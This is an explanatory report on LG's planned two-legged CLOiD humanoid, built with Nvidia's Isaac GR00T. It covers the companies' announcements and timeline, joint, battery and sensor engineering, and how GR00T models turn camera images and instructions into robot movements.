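# LG's humanoid robot built on Nvidia's Isaac GR00T

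## What LG has announced and when it is due

LG Electronics, the South Korean maker of televisions and home appliances, plans to show a two-legged humanoid robot in Las Vegas on 5 January 2027. The robot is a new version of CLOiD, which had a torso and arms on a wheeled base when LG first showed it in January 2026. In a press release of 1 December, LG Electronics (2026) promised the "First Reveal of Bipedal LG CLOiD" at LG World Premiere, its annual press conference on the day before the consumer-electronics trade show CES. *LG is bringing a two-legged CLOiD robot to CES 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the start time as 8 a.m. Pacific time and the venue as the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. LG will then display what it introduces there at its CES booth from 6 to 9 January.

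So far LG has shown the public a picture and a short teaser video. *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Nam, 2026) describes the picture on the invitation, which shows CLOiD walking into a living space and is LG's first public image of the robot on legs. A promotional image does not prove that the robot can walk. LG has not yet disclosed performance figures, detailed functions or a schedule for commercialisation, according to The Korea Daily's *LG humanoid robot CLOiD* (2026). It has not given a price either, and Gangwar finds it unclear whether the robot will ever go on sale. Unnamed sources told Nam that LG is developing three versions in different sizes and that the hands should be more dexterous. LG did not give these details with the invitation.

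LG's announcements all refer to humanoids and robot foundation models. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human upper body and arms, so the wheeled CLOiD already counts as one; a bipedal humanoid also walks on two legs. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers first train on varied data from robots and people, then adapt to a particular robot and job. Engineers hope the first stage teaches the network enough about how arms and objects move that it needs fewer examples to learn a task such as stacking metal panels. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most of the world's AI models, calls its family of robot foundation models GR00T.

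### The companies behind the name

LG is a group of companies. Koo Kwang-mo is chairman and chief executive of the holding company, LG Corp., and the operating companies under it run their own businesses. The group says it works in more than 60 countries and takes in about $140 billion a year. LG Corp. published the August announcement and LG Electronics, one of the operating companies, published the December one, and they described the robot in different words.

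Five of the operating companies have a part in the work with Nvidia:

- LG Electronics develops CLOiD and makes the robot's actuators, the drive units in its joints. It also makes cooling equipment for data centres.
- LG Innotek, a components maker, supplies sensors.
- LG Energy Solution supplies batteries.
- LG CNS, the group's IT services company, runs PhysicalWorks, a software platform for industrial robots and the data that trains them.
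- LG Uplus, a telecommunications company, brings experience in operating data centres.

Nvidia supplies the humanoid's onboard computer (Jetson Thor), GR00T, and a package of safety hardware and software called Halos for Robotics. LG therefore depends on one outside supplier for most of the robot's computing and AI, while LG affiliates supply most of the parts that move it.

### From "exploring" in June to a memorandum in August

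Koo and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met over dinner in Seoul on 5 June 2026. Two days later, Nvidia published an account of the two groups' plans, *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory to Advance Physical AI*, by its employee Madison Huang (2026). "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, usually through a machine. She wrote that LG Electronics was "exploring" the use of GR00T for its home robots and for modular robot platforms, and that it could train and test its home robots in Nvidia's simulation software before deploying them. She added that the two companies planned to develop reference robots together, which are designs that other developers can start from. She did not mention a two-legged LG robot or set a date for one.

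On 13 August, Koo and Jensen Huang signed a memorandum of understanding at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year* (Nam, 2026) lists the chief executives of LG Electronics, LG Uplus and LG CNS among those present. The next day, LG (2026) announced that it was developing a "next-generation bipedal humanoid" with GR00T and would unveil it in the first quarter of 2027.

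The other robotics plans in that announcement are less eye-catching but in places more concrete. LG committed to putting wheeled CLOiDs on a washing-machine line in Tennessee before the end of 2026. It also plans to build up PhysicalWorks to support a "data factory", a site where robots generate their own training data. LG will keep developing its own robot foundation model, which it expects to improve with data and factory experience from the joint work. It is openly adopting Nvidia's model while building a possible substitute.

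A task force of technical and business specialists from both companies is to carry out this work, from research through site trials to commercialisation. LG did not name the task force's members or state its budget.

A memorandum of understanding usually commits the parties to little. It records what they intend to do together before they negotiate contracts. The duties to deliver, buy or pay come from those later contracts, which set prices, quantities and deadlines. Some memoranda do contain binding clauses, most often on confidentiality, but this depends on the wording rather than the title. LG summarised this one in a press release without reproducing it, so an outsider cannot tell which clauses bind, if any do. Nothing that LG has disclosed would stop it from missing the first-quarter date or from later moving the humanoid to its own model.

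LG presented the signing as a shift from "strategic blueprints into full execution". That is partly fair, because the August plan has a robot, a factory, a data-centre site and dates, which the June plan lacked. But LG gave no price or sale date, and did not state the robot's height, weight, lifting capacity, walking speed or battery life. It also did not specify what work the humanoid is for. The closest it came to a specification was naming components, which does not show what the finished robot can do.

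LG has not made clear what "built on GR00T" means. It calls GR00T a foundation model, which suggests that a GR00T network will control the robot. Nam describes GR00T as a reference platform for building, training and testing humanoids, and a company can use such a platform throughout development and still put a different network in the finished product. In August, LG did not name a GR00T version.

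The memorandum also covers a vehicle project that has no direct bearing on the robot. LG plans to build a vehicle computing platform on DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's system for autonomous driving, and sell the platform to carmakers. LG's automotive electronics business centres on in-vehicle infotainment (screens, audio and navigation), and the platform would expand it into self-driving functions.

### Nvidia's change of chief executive, and back

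On 12 November 2026, three months after the signing, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, who had signed for the company, had resigned as chief executive and as a director. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, would lead the company in the interim. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reported for the Associated Press that the board rejected his offer to return, then reversed its decision only days later. He regained both positions on 23 November. Nvidia said that the vote was unanimous and that a committee of independent directors would still complete the investigation it opened after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.

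There is no sign that any of this affected the agreement with LG. Nvidia did not mention LG in either announcement. When Huang resigned, Nvidia said it expected customer commitments and its product roadmap to continue without interruption. LG Electronics sent out its CES invitation eight days after he came back.

### Timeline

LG Electronics (2026) announced the wheeled version of CLOiD on 4 January 2026 as a home robot that would work with connected appliances. At CES that month, it did simple chores such as folding towels. The table shows the status as of 5 December 2026. "AI factory" is Nvidia's term for a data centre designed for AI computing.

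| Date | Step | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | LG Electronics shows the wheeled CLOiD at CES | Done | LG Electronics; Nam |
| June 2026 | LG and Nvidia agree to cooperate on robots, data centres and vehicles | Done | Madison Huang |
| 13 August 2026 | Koo and Jensen Huang sign the memorandum | Done | Nam |
| Since August 2026 | Wheeled CLOiD on trial at the Tennessee plant | Under way | Nam |
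| By end of November 2026 | LG Electronics opens a robotics research hub in Santa Clara | Planned; opening not confirmed | Nam |
| 1 December 2026 | LG Electronics publishes the first image of the bipedal CLOiD | Done | Nam |
| 5 January 2027 | LG Electronics presents the bipedal CLOiD in Las Vegas | Planned | Gangwar |
| By 31 March 2027 | LG unveils the "next-generation bipedal humanoid" | Planned | LG |
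| First half of 2027 | LG builds a first AI factory as a reference site | Planned | LG |
| By first half of 2028 | LG builds an 80-megawatt AI factory in Cheonan, South Korea | Planned | LG |
| No date given | LG completes its own robot foundation model | Under way | LG |
| No date given | LG brings out the vehicle platform on DRIVE Hyperion | Planned | LG |

Most of the steps LG has completed are announcements, signed agreements and a trade-show demonstration. The exception is the Tennessee trial, where a wheeled CLOiD handles real parts in a working plant.

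### Whether the January robot is the one from August

The table has separate rows for the bipedal CLOiD and the humanoid that LG promised in August. They are probably the same machine, but LG has not clearly said so.

In August, LG used the name CLOiD only for the wheeled robot and left the humanoid unnamed. In December, LG Electronics headlined a bipedal CLOiD, but the summary of its release did not mention the August promise. The press did not connect the two announcements either. Nam, who had covered the August signing, did not mention the humanoid announced at the signing when reporting on the December invitation, and Yonhap's *LG to unveil its physical AI vision ahead of CES 2027* (2026) calls CLOiD LG's first bipedal humanoid.

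The evidence that these are the same robot is circumstantial but good. Both are bipedal, and 5 January falls within the window LG set in August. If CLOiD is LG's first bipedal humanoid, as Yonhap reports, a second one would have to follow within twelve weeks for LG to meet the schedule it set in August. The technology also matches. Nam lists Jetson Thor and GR00T among the Nvidia products that CLOiD uses, although he does not distinguish between the wheeled and legged versions.

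However, LG has more than one robot in progress. If Nam's sources are right about three sizes, the robot on stage may be one of several, and the reference robots that LG and Nvidia discussed in June could be different again. LG's August statements about Jetson Thor, GR00T and Halos concern the unnamed humanoid, so they apply to the robot in Las Vegas only if the two are the same. LG could clarify this on 5 January.

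The announcements also differ on where such a robot would work. LG introduced CLOiD as a household helper, then sent it to a factory, and in December put it back in a living room. LG's only reported workplace trial is in a factory, and Nam reports that LG Electronics told analysts at a recent meeting that early demand for humanoids could come from manufacturing and research and development. The Korea Daily's contrast between LG's focus on the home and Samsung's focus on manufacturing robots therefore looks too simple. Samsung has teased its own humanoid for early 2027. LG promotes its robot for the home, but the first customers may well be factories and laboratories.

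## Designing the body, from legs and joints to batteries

Whether a robot needs legs depends largely on where it works. Wheels cross flat factory floors efficiently, but thresholds and stairs in homes stop most wheeled robots. In *LG전자, CES서 두 발로 걷는 '클로이드' 첫 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, 박 (2026) describes the ability to cross these obstacles as the main attraction of a CLOiD on legs.

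Legs have other drawbacks. A typical humanoid leg has six joints: three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. A pair of legs therefore needs twelve drive units, while a simple wheeled base needs two. Legs also use energy when the robot is standing still, because the motors must keep working to hold the knees bent, while a wheeled base stays upright even with the power off. A biped can fall, which endangers people nearby as well as the robot.

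LG made much the same case in January, when it introduced a robot without legs. LG Electronics (2026) said it chose wheels for "stability, safety and cost-effectiveness", and that a low centre of gravity made the robot less likely to tip over if a child or pet bumped into it. In September, Baek Seung-tae, who heads LG's home appliance division, told reporters in Berlin that the company would still prepare wheeled models alongside bipedal ones and choose between them according to the workplace (Song, 2026, *LG Corp. Home Appliances Head*).

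### What LG has specified

The wheeled CLOiD has a head, a torso, two arms and a self-driving base that uses technology from LG's robot vacuum cleaners. The torso tilts to change the robot's height, so the robot can pick up objects from knee level upwards. It can't pick them up from the floor, which is a drawback for a robot meant to do laundry. Each arm has seven degrees of freedom, meaning seven independent ways of moving. Six are enough to put the hand at any position and angle within reach, and the seventh lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays still. Each hand has five fingers that move independently. The head contains a display, a speaker, cameras and other sensors.

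Fourteen arm joints, at least ten finger drives and two wheels make at least 26 drives, not counting the torso and head. LG did not give a total, and its announcement left out the arms' reach and lifting capacity, the driving speed and the battery's size. Other manufacturers publish such figures. Korea's Rainbow Robotics, for example, lists a 1.4-metre wheeled robot with two arms and 24 degrees of freedom that lifts 3 kg per arm, reaches 0.6 metres to the wrist, drives at 1.5 metres per second and carries a 1,270 watt-hour battery.

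No specifications are available for the bipedal version. Apart from the picture on the invitation, the only preview has been a miniature that Koo gave Jensen Huang at the August signing, according to The Investor's *Koo, Huang team up to deepen ties in humanoids*. Nam's report of three sizes and better hands still relies on unnamed sources.

If the robot comes in three sizes, as reported, each size will probably need its own set of leg joints. A robot that is 10% larger in every dimension weighs about 33% more. That weight also acts on levers that are 10% longer, so the knees need about 46% more torque (twisting force).

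### How a joint works, and what a knee needs

An actuator combines a motor, a reducer and control electronics. Current in the motor's coils pushes against magnets on the rotor and makes it spin. Small motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so the reducer, a set of gears, lowers the speed and increases the torque. The electronics compare the joint's measured angle with the target angle from the robot's software and adjust the current many times a second.

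LG has not published the robot's weight, so this estimate assumes 60 kg. When the robot stands with bent knees and its weight split evenly, each leg supports 30 kg, or 294 newtons. If the knee is 0.2 m in front of the line along which that weight acts, the knee actuator has to supply 294 × 0.2 = 59 newton-metres (Nm) just to stop the leg from folding.

A small motor from ROBOTIS, a Korean actuator maker, is 70 mm wide, weighs 340 g and delivers 0.32 Nm continuously. To produce 59 Nm at the knee without losses, it would need a reduction ratio of 184:1 (59 divided by 0.32), so the motor would turn 184 times for each full turn of the joint. Real gearboxes deliver less torque. ROBOTIS also sells this motor with a 51:1 reducer, which would deliver 16.3 Nm without losses, but the company rates it at 8.2 Nm, about half. With the same shortfall, the knee would need a ratio of 369:1.

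Gear ratios that high slow the knee. In ordinary walking, a person's knee swings at 300 degrees a second or more, which is 50 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the motor has to turn at the knee's speed multiplied by the gear ratio. A wider motor helps a lot because, at a given length, doubling the diameter quadruples the torque, as the motor maker Kollmorgen explains. The table applies that rule to a motor 120 mm wide, the width of LG's largest joint drive.

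| Motor | Torque loss in the reducer | Ratio needed for 59 Nm | Motor speed in walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mm, 0.32 Nm | None | 184:1 | 9,200 rpm |
| 70 mm, 0.32 Nm | Half | 369:1 | 18,400 rpm |
| 120 mm, 0.94 Nm | None | 63:1 | 3,100 rpm |
| 120 mm, 0.94 Nm | Half | 125:1 | 6,300 rpm |

That load is for a robot standing still on both legs. At every step, one leg takes the whole weight, which doubles the load to about 118 Nm for the same bend of the knee, and climbing stairs or landing hard adds to it. A motor can exceed its continuous rating for a short time (ROBOTIS allows 0.64 Nm), so designers have to size the joint for the worst few minutes rather than the worst instant.

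The wide motor in the table is also heavy, and the knee is a bad place for weight because the leg has to swing it. ROBOTIS's motor with its 51:1 reducer weighs 790 g. At that ratio of torque to weight, producing 59 Nm would take a 5.7 kg actuator in each knee, and the two would make up almost a fifth of the robot's weight. This is why manufacturers compete on torque per kilogram.

A high gear ratio saves motor weight, but the gears introduce backlash, the small amount of play between teeth that lets the joint move while the motor stands still. ROBOTIS's *L54-30-S500-R*, an actuator with a 502:1 reducer, has up to 0.1 degrees of backlash. At the end of a 0.6 m arm that comes to about a millimetre, and play in the other joints adds to the error. A millimetre doesn't matter when folding towels, but it may when fitting a part into a slot. A high ratio also slows the joint. The same actuator reaches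 only 23 rpm with no load, less than half of what the walking knee needs.

Gearing also makes a joint stiff against shocks. The rotor's effective inertia at the knee grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a 184:1 ratio multiplies it by almost 34,000. When a foot hits the ground hard, the rotor cannot speed up fast enough to let the knee give way, and the gear teeth bear the impact.

Heat is another constraint on the joints. A motor's torque rises in proportion to current, but the heat in its coils rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A knee motor heats up even when it holds a crouch and does no mechanical work. Heat escapes slowly from a closed joint, and the lubricant and electronics inside can withstand only limited heat.

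### LG's AXIUM actuators

LG Electronics introduced its actuator brand, AXIUM, together with the wheeled CLOiD. LG lists seven joint drives between 40 and 120 mm in diameter and two wheel drives, of 5.0 and 6.5 inches. By the diameter rule, the widest joint drive should produce about nine times the torque of the narrowest at equal length. LG gives no torque figures to check this against, and no weights, gear ratios or backlash. It says a multi-layer aluminium housing keeps components below 95°C "under heavy loads", but doesn't specify the loads.

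The actuators also recover energy. When a robot lowers an arm or slows a swinging leg, the motor can work as a generator and charge the battery. In *AXIUM*, a promotional article, LG Electronics' chief executive, Lyu, says the actuators recover about 10% of the energy "that would otherwise be lost". This is a narrower claim than a 10% increase in battery life.

LG set up a pilot line in Changwon, in south-eastern South Korea, in the first half of 2026. Its finance chief told analysts on 28 October that it spent the second half automating the equipment and improving quality and performance, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자 김창태 CFO "AI 냉각 수주 3조 돌파…로봇부품 선점*. The line may have started early, according to a July report by Wang (2026), *LG Electronics ramps up actuator hiring as AXIUM production starts early*, and The Investor confirmed in August that initial production had begun. LG wants a mass-production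 system in place by the end of the year.

Lyu plans to use the actuators in CLOiD first, supply other companies from 2027 and enter the "industrial high-torque segment" by 2030. Knees and hips need more torque than any other joints, so it is unclear whether LG will have actuators strong enough for legs before then. The 120 mm drive may already be strong enough for a humanoid of moderate size, and LG could settle the question by publishing the drive's torque.

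LG has been slower to win outside customers. Baek said in September that no order was final and that he hoped for good news in October. At the end of October, LG was still describing its efforts to win orders.

### Hands and sensors

The smallest AXIUM drive is 40 mm wide, about twice the width of a finger, so engineers can either put larger motors in the palm or forearm and pull the fingers with cables, or build much smaller drives. LG Innotek seems to be building smaller drives. 이 (2026), in *LG이노텍, 사람 손 닮아가는 로봇 기술…초소형 구동장치·촉각센서 공개*, reports that LG Innotek will show parts for robot hands at CES 2027 and expects them to be miniature finger-joint drives and tactile sensors. It is unknown whether the bipedal CLOiD's hands will use them. The timing fits the report of better hands, but LG Innotek also makes parts for other robot companies.

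LG says CLOiD's hands have "five independently actuated fingers" but has not said how many of their joints are driven separately. A finger with a single drive curls all its joints together, which is enough to hold a cup, but rolling a screw between finger and thumb takes separately driven joints. Honda's robot hand, by comparison, has 16 driven joints and 288 channels of touch data. A fingertip can press with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg, for up to 150 seconds. Honda also ran the hand through more than 450,000 durability cycles, 24,000 of which involved lifting a 5 kg weight, and designed it to absorb the shock when a finger hits an obstacle at 1.23 metres per second. LG has published nothing comparable for either version of CLOiD.

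Touch matters because a hand hides what it is holding from the cameras in the head. A tactile sensor can detect a cup starting to slip before the movement is visible. LG Innotek's *Titans Join Forces* (2026) announced that the company is developing such a sensing "skin" with the Japanese components maker TDK. The two companies are also building TDK's inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, into camera modules. A walking robot needs those measurements to detect when it is starting to tip. The first combined module is due in 2027, according to The Investor, so the robot on stage in January may well have its inertial sensor somewhere else.

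LG Innotek is further along with cameras. In October it showed a 3-megapixel camera module and a system combining several cameras and sensors. Both use an Nvidia technology that sends sensor data directly to the AI computer, bypassing the central processor. 권 (2026) reports in *LG이노텍, 엔비디아와 로봇용 센싱 솔루션 개발…내년 차세대 기술 공개* that this lets the robot react sooner, and that the two companies plan to work on robot hands next. LG Innotek has also begun mass-producing camera modules for a North American humanoid maker. The order is for tens of thousands of modules, and each robot reportedly carries five to eight, in places such as the head and hands (권, 2026, *LG이노텍, 파주서 휴머노이드 '눈' 양산…피지컬 AI 공략*). At that rate, the order would supply at least a few thousand robots.

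Its work with Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid, combines colour cameras and 3D sensors in one unit that should still work at night and in bad weather, according to The Korea Times (2026). So LG's robot will have good suppliers for its cameras and sensors, though some of its competitors will have the same ones.

### Batteries and running time

LG Energy Solution already makes cylindrical lithium-ion cells for robots. The Investor reports that some versions suit long, steady operation and others supply the bursts of power a robot needs to lift something or catch its balance. LG has not said which cells the humanoid will use, or how many.

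By a rough calculation, a robot that draws an average of 400 watts for its joints, sensors and computer would run for 2.5 hours on a 1 kilowatt-hour battery, or two hours if it keeps a fifth of the charge in reserve. If steady walking and lifting double the draw to 800 watts, the full charge would last 1.25 hours. Rainbow Robotics' larger battery would last 3.2 hours at 400 watts.

Energy recovery adds little to the running time. If braking wasted 100 of the robot's 400 watts, recovering a tenth of that would save 10 watts and add about four minutes. Even if LG's 10% applied to all the power the robot uses, the gain would be 17 minutes.

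LG cannot simply fit a bigger battery either. A common cylindrical cell, 21 mm wide and 70 mm long, stores about 18 watt-hours and weighs about 70 g, so 1 kilowatt-hour takes 56 cells and almost 4 kg. An eight-hour shift at 400 watts takes 3.2 kilowatt-hours, or more than 12 kg of cells before adding a casing. The 8.5 kg difference would raise the load on the knees by 14%, so the actuators would have to be heavier or run hotter. A wheeled robot can carry the same battery in its base, where the weight makes it steadier. For a biped, swapping batteries or charging during breaks looks more practical.

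LG Energy Solution plans to have solid-state cells for robots by 2030, too late for the January robot. These cells replace the liquid between the electrodes with a solid. They also do without the graphite that normally holds the lithium when a cell is charged, so they fit more energy into a given space. The company showed such cells in March 2026.

### How much an appliance maker's experience is worth

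LG argues that it already makes most of what goes into a robot. The company produces more than 40 million motors a year, according to 박 (2026), in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*, and Lyu puts its capacity at 45 million, across seven sites in five countries. Lyu estimates that actuators account for 40% to 50% of a robot's total cost, while Baek puts them at 60% of the cost of materials. Both men are selling actuators, but even the lower figure would make cheap actuators a real advantage.

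Much of that experience carries over. LG knows how to wind coils, buy magnets and copper in bulk, and catch defects on a fast production line. It also makes its own drive electronics, and the energy recovery in AXIUM comes from LG's appliances. Because LG makes both the motors and the electronics, its engineers can change them together when a joint runs too hot, without waiting for a supplier.

The number of motors matters less. A humanoid uses about 30 actuators by Song's figure, so 10,000 robots would need 300,000, less than 1% of LG's annual motor output. The actuators would also come in several sizes. 류 (2026) points out in *LG전자, '악시움' 앞세워 로봇 핵심부품 생태계 주도한다* that suppliers still often develop actuators separately for each robot maker, which makes economies of scale hard to achieve. LG and other Korean companies have agreed to follow a new national standard for describing an actuator's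 functions and properties. The standard should make parts easier to compare and combine, but it will not make different companies' joints interchangeable.

LG's boast of motors that exceed 100,000 rpm is irrelevant to a knee, because such a motor would need a gear ratio of 2,000:1 at the walking speed assumed above. A washing machine's motor is much closer to what a knee needs, since it turns a heavy drum and keeps reversing.

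Baek said LG can make motors more than 30% lighter than its competitors' motors, according to Im (2026), in *LG Electronics on the Verge of Winning Robot Component Orders*. Song's account of the same briefing applies the 30% to the whole product. In the ROBOTIS actuator, the motor makes up 340 of the 790 grams, so a motor 30% lighter would reduce the total weight by only 13%. LG has not named the competing products it used for the comparison.

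The reducer is the weakest part of the in-house argument. Im reports that LG has not fully acquired the technology and will combine its own development with outside purchases. According to Asiae, LG's research arm, LG Science Park, has a memorandum with SPG, a Korean reducer maker, which will supply samples and technical data, but any products would need separate contracts. The Investor's *Hiring across R&D, quality and global sales signals LG's push* reports that LG also owns about 6.56% of ROBOTIS, whose customers include Tesla and the Chinese robot maker Unitree. These are sensible moves, because LG is strongest in the half of the actuator it already knew how to make and still needs help with the reducer, which largely determines a joint's backlash and how well it survives a shock.

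Reliability is the other open question. A washing machine's motor is bolted into a frame, so LG's decades of appliance data contain nothing like the blows a robot's knee takes at every step and in occasional falls. The company says it tests its actuators for torque accuracy, thermal stability and mechanical endurance, but it does not mention impact and has published no results. The trial in Tennessee will not fill the gap because the robots there are on wheels, so it can test how CLOiD's arms and hands hold up over time, but not knees.

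## How Nvidia's GR00T models turn images and instructions into movement

The robot's software gives each actuator a target angle, and the actuator's electronics drive the joint towards it. In a robot that runs a GR00T model, a neural network produces these targets from camera images and an instruction such as "put the panel on the rack". It outputs targets for a fraction of a second of movement, then repeats this with new images until the panel is in place.

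### What the name covers

Nvidia uses the name GR00T for a development platform, a robot and a family of models. The platform, Isaac GR00T, combines models with tools for training and testing humanoids. The robot is a reference design for university research, which Nvidia based on a Unitree chassis, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. LG's August announcement uses the name for the models.

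Nvidia released GR00T N1 in March 2025, followed by N1.5 and N1.7. All three are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reports that Jensen Huang previewed a successor, GR00T N2, at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026. N2 was to be a world action model, which predicts future video and robot movements together. On 9 November 2026, Nvidia presented a world action model called GR00T 2, without the N, which is probably the finished version of N2.

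GamesBeat also lists LG Electronics among the companies "adopting" GR00T N models for industrial humanoids, a firmer term than the "exploring" Madison Huang used in June. LG's engineers have therefore probably worked with a vision-language-action model. N1 is a good example of one because Nvidia described its design in a technical paper.

### One instruction through GR00T N1

Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) uses two connected networks. A vision-language model interprets the images and the instruction, and a diffusion transformer produces the movement. The published version has 2.2 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), including 1.34 billion in the vision-language model.

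The software shrinks the camera image to 224 × 224 pixels. An image encoder then turns it into 64 tokens, each a list of numbers that describes part of the picture. The software also turns the words of the instruction, such as "put the panel on the rack", into tokens.

The 64 tokens represent 50,176 pixels, so each covers a patch about 28 pixels square, which is coarse for precise work. If the camera's view is one metre wide at the rack, a pixel spans 4.5 mm and a patch 12.5 cm. The millimetre of play that gears can add at the end of an arm would be invisible at this scale. But N1 accepts several images at once, so a camera in the hand can provide a closer view.

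The vision-language model, Eagle-2, processes the image and word tokens together. It had learned from internet data to connect the word "rack" with a rack in a picture before Nvidia added any robot data. Nvidia kept the language part fixed during the robot training, presumably to preserve that knowledge. N1 doesn't need a written reply from Eagle-2, so it passes on the numbers from Eagle-2's twelfth layer, partway through the network. Nvidia found that this was faster than using the final layer and made the robot succeed more often.

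The diffusion transformer combines these numbers with the robot's state, such as its current joint angles, and outputs a "chunk" of 16 consecutive actions. Each action is a list with one number for each part the model controls. For the wheeled CLOiD's fourteen arm joints and at least ten finger drives, a chunk would contain at least 16 × 24 = 384 numbers. Nvidia gives N1's rate as 120 actions a second, so a chunk lasts about 0.13 seconds.

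The diffusion transformer alternates between two operations. Self-attention relates the 16 actions to one another and to the robot's state, so that they form one smooth movement. Cross-attention relates the actions to the image and word tokens, which directs the movement to the specific rack and panel. If someone moves the rack, the next images show its new position and later chunks of actions adjust to it.

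The number of values needed to specify an action varies between robots. A seven-joint arm with a simple gripper needs 8, a third of CLOiD's 24. N1 therefore has a small encoder and a small decoder for each type of robot. The encoder converts the robot's joint angles and actions into lists of a standard length. Large networks shared by all robots process these lists, and the decoder converts the result into commands for that robot.

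LG would have to train an encoder and a decoder for CLOiD on recordings from the robot itself. If LG builds three sizes, as Nam's sources say, it may need to repeat this training, because the same shoulder and elbow angles put the hand in a different place when the arm is longer.

### How noise becomes a movement

Most tasks can be done in more than one way, which is a problem for a network that learns by copying. Suppose a post stands in front of the rack, and people who demonstrated the task passed the panel to the left of the post half the time and to the right the other half. If left is −1 and right is +1 on a scale for one joint, a network trained only to be close to the recordings on average does best by outputting 0, which moves the panel straight into the post.

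N1 avoids this with a method called flow matching. Training starts from a recorded chunk of movement, A, and an equally long list of random numbers, e. The software picks a value t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x = tA + (1 − t)e

At t = 0 the mix is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement. As t rises, the mix moves in a straight line from e to A, so its direction is always A − e. The network has to predict this direction from the mix, the value of t, the robot's state and the output of the vision-language model. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the true direction. Nvidia chose values of t that average about 0.4, which gives the network more practice on noisy mixes than on nearly clean ones.

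When the robot is working, it has no recording to start from, so N1 starts with random numbers. The network predicts the direction, and N1 adds a quarter of it to the numbers. It does this four times. For example, if a joint's random starting value is 0.8 and its correct target is 0.2, the direction is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so each step changes the value by −0.15. N1 does this for every number in the chunk at once.

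The table shows this example beside the one with the post, assuming a perfectly trained network and standard bell-curve noise.

| Steps taken | One recorded target: 0.2 | Two recorded targets: −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With two targets, pure noise doesn't indicate which side the recording was on, so the first prediction points towards the average of the two. But a mix with a value of 0.60 is more likely to come from a recording at +1 than from one at −1. Over the remaining steps, the predicted direction gradually turns towards +1, and the joint ends there, clear of the post. A start at −0.8 would end at −1, so the random start determines which side the joint ends on.

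The published formulas contain a sign error. The paper gives the training target as e − A, the reverse of the direction used here, but its rule for running the model adds the prediction at each step. Following both formulas would move the joint from 0.8 to 0.95 in the first step, away from the correct position. Either training on A − e or subtracting the prediction would fix this. The mistake is almost certainly in the paper and not the software, because a model with the wrong sign could not have controlled a robot.

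### From predicting movements to predicting video

Flow matching requires A, the recorded movement, which comes from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot directly while the software logs every command. A video of a person hanging up a panel contains no commands, so it doesn't provide A.

To get around this for N1, Nvidia trained an extra network on pairs of video frames taken a short time apart. One half of the network compresses the change between the frames into a short code, and the other half has to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code therefore comes to describe what changed, such as the right arm moving left. Nvidia used these codes in place of A, treating the person as one more type of robot. Similar codes matched the same arm movement across eight human and robot bodies. But a code can also pick up irrelevant changes, such as a shaking camera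 or someone walking past.

Later versions relied more on video. Nvidia also trained N1.5 to match numerical summaries of future frames, which helped it learn from human video, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025). To train N1.7, Nvidia used 20,854 hours of first-person human video, some of it with hand tracking.

*Practice Makes Precise*, Nvidia's announcement (Docca, 2026), describes GR00T 2 as an open world action model built on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for predicting and generating physical scenes. GR00T 2 uses a single diffusion transformer to predict the coming images and the robot's movements together, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). So when the robot hangs up the panel, the model predicts both how the arm will move and what the camera will show once the panel touches the rack.

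The change also affects what the model learns before robot training. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* explains that a world action model uses a video model in place of the vision-language model, which gives it a "physics prior", a learned expectation of how scenes develop. Captioned pictures can teach a network what a rack looks like, while video can also teach it that a panel released above a hook drops, and that it swings if only one corner catches. Nvidia trained Cosmos 3 on 348 million videos and 767 million images, but only 8 million samples of actions.

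Because one network predicts both the images and the movement, training pushes the two to be consistent. If the predicted images show the panel hanging on the hook, the predicted movement should be one that puts it there. But the model can still predict a hung panel while the real one slips out of the hand, and it can correct the error only when new camera images arrive.

### Why ordinary video now works as training data

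A vision-language-action model has one prediction to check in training, the movement. A world action model has two, and only one of them requires motor commands. In its simplest form, the training error is the sum of an image error and a movement error. With a clip of a person hanging up a panel, training can go like this:

1. The software splits the clip into a present frame and the frames that follow.
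2. The network receives the present frame and a description of the task, and predicts the later frames.
3. Training compares the prediction with the real later frames, which are already in the clip. The clip has no motor commands, so the software leaves out the movement error.
4. The correction changes layers that the network also uses to predict movement.
5. When a robot recording comes up, both errors count, and the same layers learn which commands produce the change in the picture.

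Human video teaches the model what should happen to the panel, and robot recordings teach it how to make that happen with a particular body. *XPACE* (2026), a paper on a separate research model of the same type, similarly found that human data broadened what the model could learn, while robot demonstrations tied that knowledge to commands a robot could carry out. Continuing to train on human data while adapting the model to a robot also made the model more robust.

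Hand tracking can provide a rough substitute for motor commands. Nvidia's EgoHand model reconstructs the three-dimensional motion of hands from video, giving a path for the wrist and fingers but no joint commands for a robot.

*Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает* (Antipov, 2026) gives the exact number of hours of data that Nvidia used to pretrain GR00T 2. Pretraining is the broad first stage of training, before engineers adapt the model to a job. The last column lists what each kind of recording typically lacks.

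| Type of recording | Hours | Share | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 402,730 | 92.3% | Motor commands and contact forces |
| People using a handheld gripper | 10,184 | 2.3% | The joint angles of a robot arm |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5.4% | Often contact forces |

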